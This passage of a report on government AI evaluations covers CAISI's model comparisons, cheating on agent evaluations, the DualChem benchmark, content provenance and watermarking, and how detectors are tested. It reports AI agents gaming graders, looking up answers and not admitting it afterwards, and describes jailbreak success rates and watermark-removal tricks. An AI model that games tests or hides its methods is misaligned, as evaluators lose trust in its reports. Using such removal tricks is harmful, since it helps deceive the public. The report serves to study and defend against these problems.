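The size of the gap depended on the subject. In a table that NIST later published with an evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, V3.1 scored 89.0% on the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, against 90.2% for Opus 4. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, V3.1 solved 40.0% and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. NIST announced that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering. On SWE-bench Verified, that model scored 66.7% and V3.1 scored 54.8%, a difference of about 12 percentage points.

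DeepSeek's security results were worse. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions. NIST also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

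By May 2026, CAISI (2026) had compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with three other models on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the center's scale of ability, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek had an even chance on some task, Opus 4.6 would have a chance of about 76% and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

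The center estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The center used different benchmarks, including two that are not public. DeepSeek trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on a private set of abstract puzzles, but matched or beat it on all three mathematics tests. Training on public questions would produce this pattern. But DeepSeek also trailed by 14 points on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so such training can't fully explain the results.

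CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Its full table includes all nine, but a chart comparing them with the benchmarks DeepSeek chose shows only those on which DeepSeek lagged. A reader who saw only the chart would think the gap was wider than it was.

DeepSeek had also become more competitive on price. It was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks in the cost comparison, and its cost across the seven ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. The center counted only tasks that both models solved, so that a model would not appear cheaper by spending little on tasks it failed.

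The estimated Chinese lag fell from eight months in the May report to six in the July report, but the gap may not have narrowed, because the tests also changed. The July report left out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek had been 33 points behind GPT-5.5, and added ExploitBench. All these estimates also predate newer models from both countries. The center has since tested Kimi K3 jointly with the UK AI Security Institute, but NIST describes those results as preliminary and limited to selected cyber tests.

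### When models cheat

An agent can score well on a task without doing it. In 2025 the center searched the transcripts of its past evaluations for such cases. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds the answer, for example in an online walkthrough. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the scoring software without doing what the task's author intended. One test asked agents to disrupt a server by exploiting a specific flaw, but some overwhelmed it with traffic instead.

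Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. It accounted for at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and about the same on SWE-bench Verified, but 4.8% on the center's own version of CVE-Bench, which tests agents on known software flaws. An average can hide a large effect on one model, especially in a small benchmark such as CVE-Bench, which had 15 tasks in this analysis. If a model solved eight legitimately and two by cheating, its apparent score would be 10/15, or 67%. Counting the two as failures gives 8/15, or 53%. Discarding them gives 8/13, or 62%, which assumes that the model would have done as well on those two tasks as on the rest. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* allows evaluators to discard cheated runs when they are rare, but suggests automatically marking them as failures when cheating is common.

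Agents produce too much text for people to read, so CAISI uses several language models as reviewers and combines their judgements. It deliberately set early versions to flag too many cases, because people could dismiss a false alarm but would never see a case the software missed. Giving the reviewing models the intended solution made them more reliable. People then confirmed every successful case in the published figures, though CAISI acknowledges that it may have missed others.

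Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. Every model tried at least once to guess an answer on Cybench, and none succeeded. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating on cyber tasks had tried to cheat. According to CyberScoop, the models didn't reliably admit this when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Reviewers therefore need to check an agent's actions as well as its account of them.

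The center has made some cheating harder by running coding tests offline and limiting cyber tests to approved websites and software downloads. It has also rewritten unclear rules, such as a prompt that forbade agents to look up any further information about a flaw, although human researchers would normally inspect the program's source code. Stricter limits make scores easier to compare, but they can also make a model look less capable than it would be for an attacker with ordinary internet access.

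### The choice of Chinese models

Every assessment described so far was of a Chinese model, with American models included only for comparison. One objection is that the center is using scientific tests to promote trade, and its superiors have encouraged that reading. When the first DeepSeek report came out, Secretary Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A presentation by NIST (2026) lists helping the adoption of American AI abroad and tracking competition with China among the center's areas of focus.

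The objection is right about the choice of subjects. The AI Action Plan told the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and its mandate includes assessing adversaries' systems. The choice is also practical, because a developer who has released a model's weights can't withdraw access after an unwelcome report, while an American company could leave its voluntary agreement. The reported pause on publication in June 2026 may have widened the imbalance.

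This criticism is less convincing when applied to the measurements. The center discloses its settings, budgets and most of its benchmarks, so another laboratory could download GLM-5.2 and repeat much of the work. Some results were also unfavorable to companies selling American AI. The center found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was often cheaper than its nearest American rival and that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world at its release. The same report showed that Mythos Preview was far better than GLM-5.2 at building cyberattacks, which does not make the American model look safe.

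Other choices are harder to defend. For its September 2025 report, CAISI counted how often models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and found four times as many in DeepSeek's answers as in the American models'. The finding is useful, but a test for only one government's propaganda can't show that the other models are neutral. Cheating could bias comparisons more subtly. All the models that CAISI names as having cheated successfully were American, so including those runs would slightly favor the American models. To its credit, CAISI found and published this itself.

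The agency could answer more of the criticism by publishing its list of benchmarks before each round of testing and by writing full, separate reports on released American models.

### A platform for hidden data

Another part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, launched a testing program called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. Outside organisations supply a task and data that nobody else can access (NIST, 2026). Developers submit their own models, and NIST runs and scores them without releasing the data. A hospital, for instance, could find out how well several models read its scans without giving the scans to an AI company.

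The platform opened with three tests, described in NIST's *AITE Overview*. In each, a model receives text and an image and answers in text.

| Test | Number of trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

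A detection cost function is useful when one kind of mistake is worse than another. Its usual form is:

Cost = (cost of a miss × miss rate × share of images with an event) + (cost of a false alarm × false alarm rate × share without one)

Suppose 5% of images show an emergency, and a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed emergency as 20. A model that misses 10% of emergencies and raises false alarms on 5% of other images has an average weighted error of about 0.15 per image. One that misses 30% of emergencies but raises false alarms on only 1% of other images has a weighted error of about 0.31. The second model is right more often (97.6% of the time against 94.8%), but it would be the worse choice for a fire service. These weights are invented, and a different service might reasonably choose others.

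Keeping the data hidden prevents contamination, and the large number of trials makes the scores precise. With 10,000 independent trials and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is only 0.3 percentage points. Neither feature guarantees that the labels are right or that the task resembles real work. At launch NIST had results from one example model, and it is using the first phase to refine its procedures with outside partners. AITE's design is promising, but its tests still need validation across many models.

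NIST plans to publish each model's name and scores, along with a measure of the scores' uncertainty. It eventually wants to have hundreds of tasks, but NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting the current results to carry over to new data or tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can choose not to take part.

### DualChem

Many chemistry questions are *dual-use*, meaning the same answer could help a student with an experiment or someone making a weapon. DualChem, which Scale published in October 2026, tests how models handle these questions. It came from a research agreement signed in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop, and its experts helped decide the scope and question types.

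Chemistry experts wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them before Scale included them. The company kept the data private. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that Scale then tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50% accuracy. The best reached about 67%.

Scale also measured uplift and found that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one. This rise is better evidence of practical help than the models' own scores, but it still comes from answering questions, not from laboratory work. The result also may not apply to people with no training in chemistry.

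The safeguards results are harder to interpret. Models often recognised that a question was dual-use and answered it anyway. That can be the right decision, since a model that refused every such question would be of little use to chemists. But FedScoop reported that Scale's researchers found no sign that models refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, as they would under a sensible policy. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings.

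Scale has a commercial interest in the project because it builds evaluations for companies and governments and hopes to repeat the project in other fields. Scale leaves the policy decisions to the government.

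## Guidance on tracing, watermarking and detecting AI-generated content

People who come across a suspicious photograph usually have only the image to examine, not the model that may have produced it. The guidance for that situation is NIST's synthetic content report, AI 100-4, published in November 2024. The report is an overview of techniques rather than a standard. It sets no requirements, and NIST doesn't endorse the products named in it. NIST does not appear to have issued further guidance on the subject since then, although several of the techniques have changed.

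NIST divides the techniques into two groups. *Provenance data tracking* means recording where content came from, either in signed metadata or in a watermark. It works for genuine photographs as well as AI-generated ones. *Synthetic content detection* means checking content afterwards for such a record or for unintended traces left by a generator.

### How a signed record works

Anyone can change the date or place in a photograph's ordinary metadata with free software. C2PA's specification, known to users as Content Credentials, makes such changes detectable. If a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA, the process has five steps:

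1. Hash the file. The camera runs the picture through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. The calculation skips the part of the file that will hold the record.
2. Write the claims. The camera writes statements, which C2PA calls assertions, about the picture. Every record needs at least two: what the signer did, such as "created" or "edited", and the hash, which ties the record to this file. Others may give the time, the place or the use of AI. A short list called the claim then binds the assertions together.
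3. Sign. The camera signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. A certificate names the key's owner and contains a matching public key, with which anyone can check the signature.
4. Attach. The camera puts the finished record, or manifest, inside the picture file. Software can also store the record elsewhere, for example when the file format has no room for it.
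5. Verify. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and looks up whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's list of trusted ones.

If a newspaper editor then crops the picture, the editing software writes a second record, lists the original as its "parent" and signs the record with its own key. A reader can follow the chain back to the camera if every program along the way supports C2PA.

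The check has several possible results. In C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), "valid" means that nobody has tampered with the record or the content, while "trusted" means that the signer is also on the trust list. Anyone can make a certificate, so a forger could make one in the name of a well-known news agency and use it to sign an AI-generated picture of a flood. The record would be valid, and a reader who didn't notice that it wasn't marked "trusted" would be fooled.

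### What the signature proves

A trusted result is strong evidence only that the holder of a particular key signed these statements about this file, and that nobody has changed either since. A time stamp from an independent service also shows that both existed by a certain date. C2PA (2025) explicitly makes no judgement about whether the statements are true. A photographer could name the wrong town, or point the camera at a screen showing an AI-generated image of a flood. NIST also notes that a camera may sign a picture that its built-in AI has already altered.

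Camera makers have begun to work on detecting photos of screens. Sony says its *Camera Authenticity Solution* can check that the camera saw a three-dimensional subject and not a flat display, though the check would not reveal a staged scene. In September 2026 Apple published the design of a camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro that signs the data at the sensor and then develops the picture on Apple's servers under an Apple signature. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), this moves trust away from C2PA, and developers quickly objected that someone could still photograph a screen. NIST had expected most of the techniques in its report to be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. Apple's design suggests that signing may arrive sooner, but perhaps without sharing C2PA's trust list.

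Signatures also depend on keeping the private keys secret. A camera often works offline, so its key has to be stored inside it, where a thief with the right equipment might extract it. The thief could then sign fakes that would pass as trusted until the authority cancelled the certificate. Cancelling it would also cast doubt on the owner's genuine pictures, unless time stamps showed that they predated the theft.

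When NIST wrote its report, C2PA's trust list was unfinished and there was no formal way to show that a product followed the specification. C2PA launched a conformance program in June 2025. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and C2PA warned buyers of a queue. The program sets security requirements for products that sign files, and a signer's certificate records which security level the product met. Products outside the program can still use the specification, but other software may not recognise their records.

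In AI 100-4, NIST described C2PA in about a page, observed that C2PA had mainly assessed its own potential harms, and left a real security review to others. C2PA gives the report too much credit by listing it among the independent reviews of its specification.

### When a platform strips the record

Suppose the newspaper posts its flood picture on a social network, which shrinks it to save bandwidth. The network's software may write a new file without the record, and a screenshot loses the record too. A viewer's software would then find no Content Credentials, as it would for a photograph from an old camera or an AI-generated picture from a tool that never adds them. Even if the network copied the record, the hash would no longer match the smaller picture.

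C2PA advises people to be cautious about content with missing or invalid credentials. This is sensible for invalid credentials, but missing ones are weak evidence that a picture is fake while most genuine pictures have none. Spight (2026) put the share of online images with C2PA credentials below 1%, but the figure comes from the announcement of a conference talk, which is a weak source. If 1% of genuine pictures and no fake ones had trusted credentials, finding none would raise the odds that a picture was fake by only about 1%. The warning would be far more useful where nearly everyone signs their pictures, such as in a news agency's own archive.

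Flawed provenance information may do more harm than none. NIST cites research in which people trusted even non-deceptive pictures less when the provenance information was marked as incomplete or falsified than when they saw none.

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online repository. Software can find it using either an identifier hidden in the picture as a watermark or a *fingerprint*, a value calculated from what the picture looks like. A fingerprint stays similar when someone resizes the picture, whereas a hash changes completely. In 2024 NIST noted that C2PA did not yet specify any schemes for either method, but C2PA now maintains a public list of schemes.

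Fingerprints can retrieve the wrong record. If someone added a body to the photo of the flooded street, the altered picture might still match the original's fingerprint and bring up the original's trusted record. C2PA therefore recommends that a person review any record found this way.

### The ISO version

C2PA's specification does not yet appear to be an ISO standard. ISO's *Authenticity of Information* shows that members were considering a draft, ISO/DIS 22144, in January 2025. The draft was on a fast track, so approval would have led straight to publication. ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* records that at least one organisation consulted on the draft, the information science society itself, voted "no". It thought the technical details were fine but wanted out-of-date references corrected.

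DIN, the German standards body, lists the project as ISO/CD 22144 in *Authenticity of information* (2025). "CD" stands for committee draft, an earlier stage than the text had reached in January 2025. The project therefore seems to have gone back a step, though the listing gives no reason. In October 2026, however, Spight described version 2.3 as still on the fast track. C2PA has moved on to version 2.4, so an ISO edition could easily be behind the version companies use by the time it comes out.

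ISO's related standard, *JPEG Trust* (2025), sets out a framework for recording the authenticity, provenance and integrity of media, and its first part is already due for revision. WITNESS's *Human Rights In Standards* (2025) reports that C2PA's specifications are being adopted into JPEG Trust. A buyer who asks for "the ISO standard" on provenance should specify whether they mean JPEG Trust or C2PA's specifications.

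### Watermarks and the word-list test

A watermark is part of the pixels, sounds or words, so it can survive copying that removes an attached record. Some watermarks are visible, like the logo across a stock photograph, while covert ones need a detector. A simple covert method changes the last binary digit of certain pixels' brightness values, so 200 might become 201. Nobody would see the difference, but saving the picture in a compressed format can destroy the watermark.

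More robust watermarking methods spread the signal more widely. Software can adjust the balance between coarse and fine detail across the whole picture, or hide a pattern in the random noise from which many image generators start. Google's SynthID for images uses one machine-learning model trained to add the watermark and another trained to find it.

Text is harder to watermark than images because a changed word is much easier to notice than a changed pixel. The best-known method influences which words (strictly, tokens, which may be parts of words) the model chooses as it writes. At each step, the software uses the preceding word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half, and makes the words in one half slightly more likely. After "the river burst its", a model will almost always write "banks", whichever half contains it, but after "the water was", it could continue with "deep",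 "high" or "rising", and the software makes it more likely to choose a word from the favoured half. The halves change at every step, so no word is always favoured and a reader sees nothing unusual.

The detector needs the key, but not the model. It recreates the two halves at each step and counts the favoured words. In unmarked text, about half the words should be favoured by chance, as with heads in a series of coin tosses. For a text of *n* words, the standard test is:

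z = (favoured words − n/2) / √(n/4)

The result, *z*, is the number of standard deviations between the count of favoured words and the number expected by chance. In a 200-word text, the expected number is 100. If the detector finds 130, then z = (130 − 100) / √50, or about 4.2. Only one or two in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

The test treats each word as an independent coin toss. A phrase repeated 20 times adds the same result 20 times, which can produce a high score by chance, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

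### Paraphrasing, cropping and false alarms

Paraphrasing weakens this watermark quickly because each division depends on the preceding word, so a word keeps its part of the signal only if both it and the word before it survive. If someone replaces half the words at random, only about a quarter of these pairs remain. The expected count in the 200-word text then falls from 130 to about 108, and z falls to about 1.1, a score that roughly one unmarked text in seven would reach. According to NIST, paraphrasing does much less damage to the watermark in texts longer than about 400 words, which contain more signal.

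Quoting a short passage has a similar effect. With 65% of the words favoured, as in the example, a 50-word extract would score only 2.1 on average. The operator could lower the threshold to catch it, but would then accuse more innocent writers. The operator could also make the model choose favoured words more often, but that might make the writing worse.

The table shows this trade-off. The last three columns give the length at which an average marked text reaches the threshold. About half of the marked texts of that length would still fall short.

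| Threshold for z | False alarms per million unmarked texts | Words needed if 55% are favoured | If 65% are favoured | If 80% are favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 23,000 | 400 | 44 | 11 |
| 3 | About 1,350 | 900 | 100 | 25 |
| 4 | About 32 | 1,600 | 178 | 44 |

No watermark setting works when the model has only one possible output. NIST gives the example of completing "1 + 1 =", where a person and a machine would write the same thing. Computer code and lists of facts have a milder form of the same problem.

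Cropping a picture can shift its contents, so the detector looks for the message in the wrong place. A designer can repeat the message across the picture, but each copy takes up room. A picture that can hold 1,000 bits without visible damage can carry one 1,000-bit message or ten copies of a 100-bit message. Adding more bits would change the picture more noticeably.

Deliberate attacks are harder to resist than accidental damage. An attacker can add noise to a picture and then use AI to clean it up, which removes many watermarks along with the noise. Researchers have proved that this works against any watermark that keeps the picture close to an unmarked original. The proof doesn't cover methods that build the mark into the picture from the start, but attackers have removed some of those too. For text, a user can ask a chatbot to put an emoji after every word and then delete the emojis. The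 half of the vocabulary the watermark favoured for each word depended on the emojis, so the remaining text no longer fits the pattern. Someone running an open model can often delete the watermarking code.

Forgery may be the more serious problem in some cases. If someone changes "unsafe" to "safe" in a watermarked article about a bridge, the watermark still identifies the article as the AI company's output. An attacker can also prompt a model many times to work out some of the words its watermark favours, then use them to write a text that seems to come from the model.

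If a company publishes the key to its watermark detector, anyone can check for the mark, but attackers can also test their edits until the mark disappears. If it keeps the key private, everyone has to rely on the company's own checking service. NIST worried in 2024 that people would need a separate service for every developer. *OpenAI pushes content credentials further into generated media* (2026) reports that OpenAI was advancing support for both Content Credentials and SynthID, along with a verification tool. Such cooperation reduces the number of services people have to check, but it doesn't help detect content from models whose developers add no mark.

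### Detection without a mark

If the flood picture has neither a record nor a watermark, it can only be judged by its contents. A *classifier* is a program that learns from examples labelled as genuine or synthetic, then scores how likely new content is to be synthetic. The user sets a cutoff score above which content is called AI-generated. A lower cutoff catches more fakes but also wrongly flags more genuine material.

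Classifiers can use both clues that people might notice and statistical traces that people can't see. The table gives some of the clues that NIST lists and why each may stop working.

| Content | Clue | Why the clue may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of people | Mismatched earrings or reflections in the eyes | Newer generators make fewer such mistakes |
| Photographs | Absence of the faint noise pattern that a real camera sensor leaves | Resizing and compression weaken the pattern in genuine pictures too |
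| Video | Implausible blinking or breathing | A generator can learn more natural movement |
| Speech | Missing breaths and pauses | A generator can add them, and background noise can hide them |
| Text | Words that a language model finds very predictable | An unusual prompt or a paraphrase makes the text less predictable |

A classifier becomes less accurate as new generators appear because it learns the traces that particular generators leave. One trained on images from three models may miss images from a fourth that leaves different traces. Developers also fix flaws that make generated content recognizable, whether or not they mean to avoid detection. NIST describes how an attacker who has a language model's weights can deliberately train the model against a detector until the detector does little better than guessing. The accuracy figures in NIST's report date from 2022 to 2024, before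 today's generators.

Retraining classifiers on new examples helps, but new generators appear before anyone has collected examples of their output. Watermarks and signed records have an advantage here because a developer can add the same ones to a new model's output. Classifiers are still needed for content from the many tools that add neither.

Detectors can also be unfair. NIST reports that they more often label English text as AI-generated when the writer is not a native speaker, perhaps because such writers use more common words and phrases. Detectors have also led to false accusations of cheating against students. Much content is also only partly synthetic, which makes it hard to label. If someone uses AI to remove a lamp post from a real photograph, neither "real" nor "AI-generated" describes the result well, and whether the change matters depends on why the viewer cares about the picture.

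### Safeguards against abusive sexual imagery

NIST devotes a separate part of the report to sexual imagery of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent. It lists six kinds of safeguard:

- filtering abusive material out of training data;
- filtering users' requests, including with lists of blocked words and warning messages;
- blocking harmful outputs before the user sees them;
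- sharing hashes of confirmed images, so that platforms can recognise copies;
- using watermarks and metadata to help trace such images;
- red-teaming and testing models for the ability to produce them, within the limits of the law.

Most of these safeguards aim to prevent the images or stop their spread, because a label doesn't undo the harm to the person shown.

### Combining the techniques

NIST's main conclusion is that none of the techniques is a comprehensive solution on its own. For a picture, it suggests attaching signed metadata, which can hold much more information than a watermark, and also embedding a robust watermark, which is more likely to survive as the picture moves between platforms. For high-stakes uses such as election security, NIST recommends several layers of defence.

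C2PA agrees, though it has an interest in presenting its own specification as the framework for the layers. In January 2026, Microsoft researchers analysed a similar set of techniques in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026): signed provenance, invisible watermarks and fingerprints.

Someone checking the flood picture could start with the most informative technique and move to the next only if it fails. Software would look first for a signed record in the file, then for a watermark, and then for a fingerprint match in a repository. A classifier and a human examiner would come last. The next table shows what each might find.

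| Situation | Record in the file | Watermark | Fingerprint | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed and watermarked picture, still in its original file | Full history | Found | Match, if a repository has the record | Not needed |
| The same picture after a screenshot | Lost | Often survives | Probable match | May help, but the quality is worse |
| AI-generated picture from a tool that adds no marks | None | None | No match | The main technical evidence |
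| Genuine picture from an old camera | None | None | No match | May wrongly flag it |

The combination handles accidents much better than determined deception. If a platform removed 90% of records, the watermark failed for 20% of pictures and the fingerprint for 30%, and these failures were independent, all three would fail for only about 5% of pictures (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3). But a person who wants to deceive can use an open model that adds no record or watermark. The first three techniques then fail together, leaving only the classifier, which becomes outdated fastest.

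The techniques can also give conflicting results. If someone photographs an AI-generated image on a screen, the new picture might carry both a trusted record from the camera and a watermark from the AI generator. Software that checked only the record would classify it as a photograph. Software should check both and report the conflict for a person to investigate, since a genuine photograph with a forged watermark would produce much the same results.

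### The privacy objection

A record that shows viewers where a picture came from can show the same information to the police, an abusive partner or a hostile government. If the flood photographer had been filming soldiers, the time, place and camera in the record could help the army identify the photographer. NIST acknowledges that leaked metadata could in extreme cases enable human rights abuses. Covert watermarks raise a particular concern because they are designed to last and users may not know about them. Checking a picture can also leave a trail if the viewer's software has to fetch the record from somebody else's server.

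Privacy groups pressed NIST on this before the report was final. The World Privacy Forum asked NIST to address the "digital exhaust" in metadata and to cover biometric data, according to its *WPF advises NIST regarding synthetic content and data governance*. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a later World Privacy Forum review of the C2PA specification, examines C2PA's connections to identity systems and external repositories, and its records as a new source of data for others to store and use.

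A provenance record need not name anyone. C2PA presents its system as opt-in, and a camera or editing program can sign in its own name instead of its user's. Users can also leave out or redact details such as location. These protections depend on the companies that make the tools. NIST notes that C2PA's recommendations about consent are not enforceable, so a careless or malicious company could still expose its users. A signature that names no one can also help identify a person. If each camera had its own certificate, anyone could tell that two pictures came from the same camera, and a single picture posted under the owner's name would link the owner to all the others.

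Apple's design avoids exposing the photographer's identity to every viewer by putting the company's signature on the finished picture. But as critics quoted by InfoQ pointed out, anonymity then depends on Apple's cloud, so the photographer has to trust Apple.

Platforms remove metadata, often to protect their users, but C2PA's repositories weaken that protection because they exist to restore the removed records. A photographer who strips the location from a picture before posting it may not realise that a watermark leads back to a full copy of the record. C2PA lets software send a repository only the watermark's identifier, not the picture, which limits what the operator learns about the person checking. C2PA leaves each repository's privacy policy to its operator.

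The opt-in argument also becomes weaker as C2PA spreads. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, sees signs that C2PA could become the default way to authenticate content. If viewers learn to distrust pictures without a record, a witness to a crime will have to choose between being safe and being believed. Camera makers could make that choice less harsh by signing pictures in the device's name under a certificate shared by many cameras, leaving location off unless the user turns it on, and asking before they store a copy elsewhere. News organisations could help by checking a vulnerable source's original file privately and publishing the picture under their own signature.

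## How content authentication tools are tested

An editor who runs the flood picture through a detector might get a score of 0.8, on a scale where 1 means almost certainly synthetic. The score is useful only if the editor knows how often the detector scores genuine photographs that high. NIST measures this in four steps:

1. Testers assemble genuine and synthetic items and record which is which.
2. They keep the answers from the people who built the detectors.
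3. Each detector scores every item. Developers may run their own software and send in the scores, or hand the software to NIST, which runs it on data they never see.
4. Testers compare the scores with the answers and report the error rates.

The first and hardest step is assembling the test material. If testers make the fakes themselves, they know the right answers, but their fakes may be unlike those people meet online. Suspicious items collected from the internet are more realistic, but testers have to work out which are genuine and may get some wrong.

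### Error rates and false alarms

The *true positive rate* is the share of synthetic items that a detector flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged items that are actually synthetic depends on both rates and on how common synthetic items are.

Suppose a platform checks a million images, of which 1% are synthetic. A detector that catches 90% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones will raise 9,000 correct alarms and 49,500 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are right, although it classifies about 95% of the images correctly. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of genuine and synthetic images, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

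The table shows what happens with the same million images when the platform raises the cutoff score of an imaginary detector.

| Cutoff | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 15% | 9,700 | 148,500 | 6% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| High | 70% | 1% | 7,000 | 9,900 | 41% |
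| Very high | 40% | 0.1% | 4,000 | 990 | 80% |

A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff. The *area under the curve* (AUC) reduces the curve to one number, which equals the chance that a random synthetic item scores higher than a random genuine one. If two synthetic pictures score 0.9 and 0.4 and two genuine ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the synthetic picture scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

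AUC makes it easy to compare detectors without agreeing on a cutoff, but it doesn't show whether the scores are sensible probabilities. A detector that gives every fake 0.02 and every genuine item 0.01 has a perfect AUC, yet a user who flags everything above 0.5 will catch nothing. For this reason NIST's Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, also reported the *Brier score*:

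Brier score = average of (score − answer)²

The score is the average squared difference between the detector's answer and the correct one, which is 1 for a synthetic item and 0 for a genuine one. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. NIST calculates the average separately for synthetic and genuine items and usually gives the two equal weight. A platform where 1% of images are synthetic would do better to give the genuine ones 99% of the weight.

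### The Open Media Forensics Challenge

NIST began testing media forensics tools on a large scale for a program that ran from 2017 to 2020 at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *NIST Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC Briefing for IIRD)* (Guan, 2025) describes the public challenge that followed, which is open to participants from any country. Its tasks include detecting edited images and videos, deepfakes, and messages hidden in pictures.

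NIST used a data team independent of the teams building detectors, to prevent anyone from designing the test around a particular tool. Software logged the edits, so the testers had a reliable record of what had changed and where. The team also imitated ordinary and deliberate damage, for instance by compressing a picture or photographing it again.

Guan's *NIST Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC)* lists about 16,000 images for the main editing task but only 118 videos for the first deepfake video task. If half of those videos were fake and a detector caught 90% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 80% to 95%. The real uncertainty would be larger, because the videos came from only 19 editing logs and a detector that misses one video tends to miss related ones. NIST later planned a set of about 1,500 videos.

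Besides AUC, NIST reports the share of fakes that each system catches at a false positive rate of 5%. That rate may suit an investigator with a few suspicious files, but it is too high for a large platform. If 1% of the platform's images were synthetic, even a detector that caught every fake would be right about only 17% or so of the images it flagged.

More than 800 people from over 200 organisations have been involved, though Guan's count includes organisers and people who only received the data. Guan also warns against comparing results from different years, because the datasets became harder. Lower scores could therefore reflect better fakes rather than worse detectors.

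### Generators against detectors

NIST's GenAI program tests the makers of synthetic content and the makers of detectors together. In the text pilot, which began in April 2024, generator teams received about 25 news articles on each topic and had their software write a summary of up to 250 words. Detector teams then scored a mix of these and human-written summaries, without seeing the articles or the answers. Both sides could improve their systems between rounds.

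| Round for detectors | AI summaries | Human summaries | Outside detector teams | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 40 | 11 | 50 |
| 2 | 430 | 100 | 8 | 137 |
| 3 | 1,503 | 180 | 6 | 161, including one from NIST |

The results varied too widely for a single accuracy figure to describe "AI text detectors". In the first round, the best entry had an AUC of 0.996 against summaries by GPT-3.5 and 1.000 against those by GPT-4. Another gave nearly every text a score close to zero, so it would have classified almost everything as human. In the third round, one detector had an AUC of 0.008 against a particular generator, which means it almost always rated the human summaries as more likely to be AI-generated than the AI-generated ones.

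Iyer and colleagues concluded that detectors generally improved over the three rounds, but acknowledged that the test sets differed. There are other reasons for caution. Five of the eleven teams had left by the third round, and one team made 92 of the 161 entries. Teams also saw their scores after each entry, so they could have tuned their detectors to the test even though the answers were hidden.

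The pilot was also too small to establish a very low false positive rate. If a detector made no mistakes on the 180 human summaries, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. At that rate, 990,000 genuine items would produce more than 16,000 false alarms. The pilot also left out text that a person and an AI wrote together, which is now common in offices and universities.

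NIST has planned several further tests, but it is behind schedule with at least one. It posted the plan for a second text challenge in September 2025, but its *GenAI* page for the challenge still gives no dates for either main phase. Teams of "prompters" will try to make models write both accurate and misleading texts, and detectors will also have to predict how many readers would believe the texts. In October 2026, NIST listed image and audio challenges as coming soon, although an earlier plan, NIST's *GenAI Image Discriminators Evalplan*, had described a 2025 pilot for image detectors.

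### Where the 45–50% drop comes from

Another planned test uses faces of people who do not exist, which NIST alters to fool detectors while keeping them realistic to human eyes. NIST's *GenAI* page on deepfakes explains the need for the test by citing a "performance degradation of 45-50%" when detectors move from academic evaluation to "operational deployment". The figures match those in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), but that study did not measure performance in deployment.

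The researchers collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly fake. The items came from 88 websites and covered 52 languages. A team of seven labelled them by tracing original sources and looking for signs of manipulation, and excluded any items it could not settle. The researchers then compared open-source detectors' AUC on this material with their AUC on the datasets in the papers that introduced the detectors.

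The table averages the scores that the study gives for three open-source detectors in each medium, and adds the best commercial result.

| Medium | Open-source AUC, original data | Open-source AUC, 2024 data | Relative drop | Best commercial AUC, 2024 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 41% | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 48% | 0.93 |
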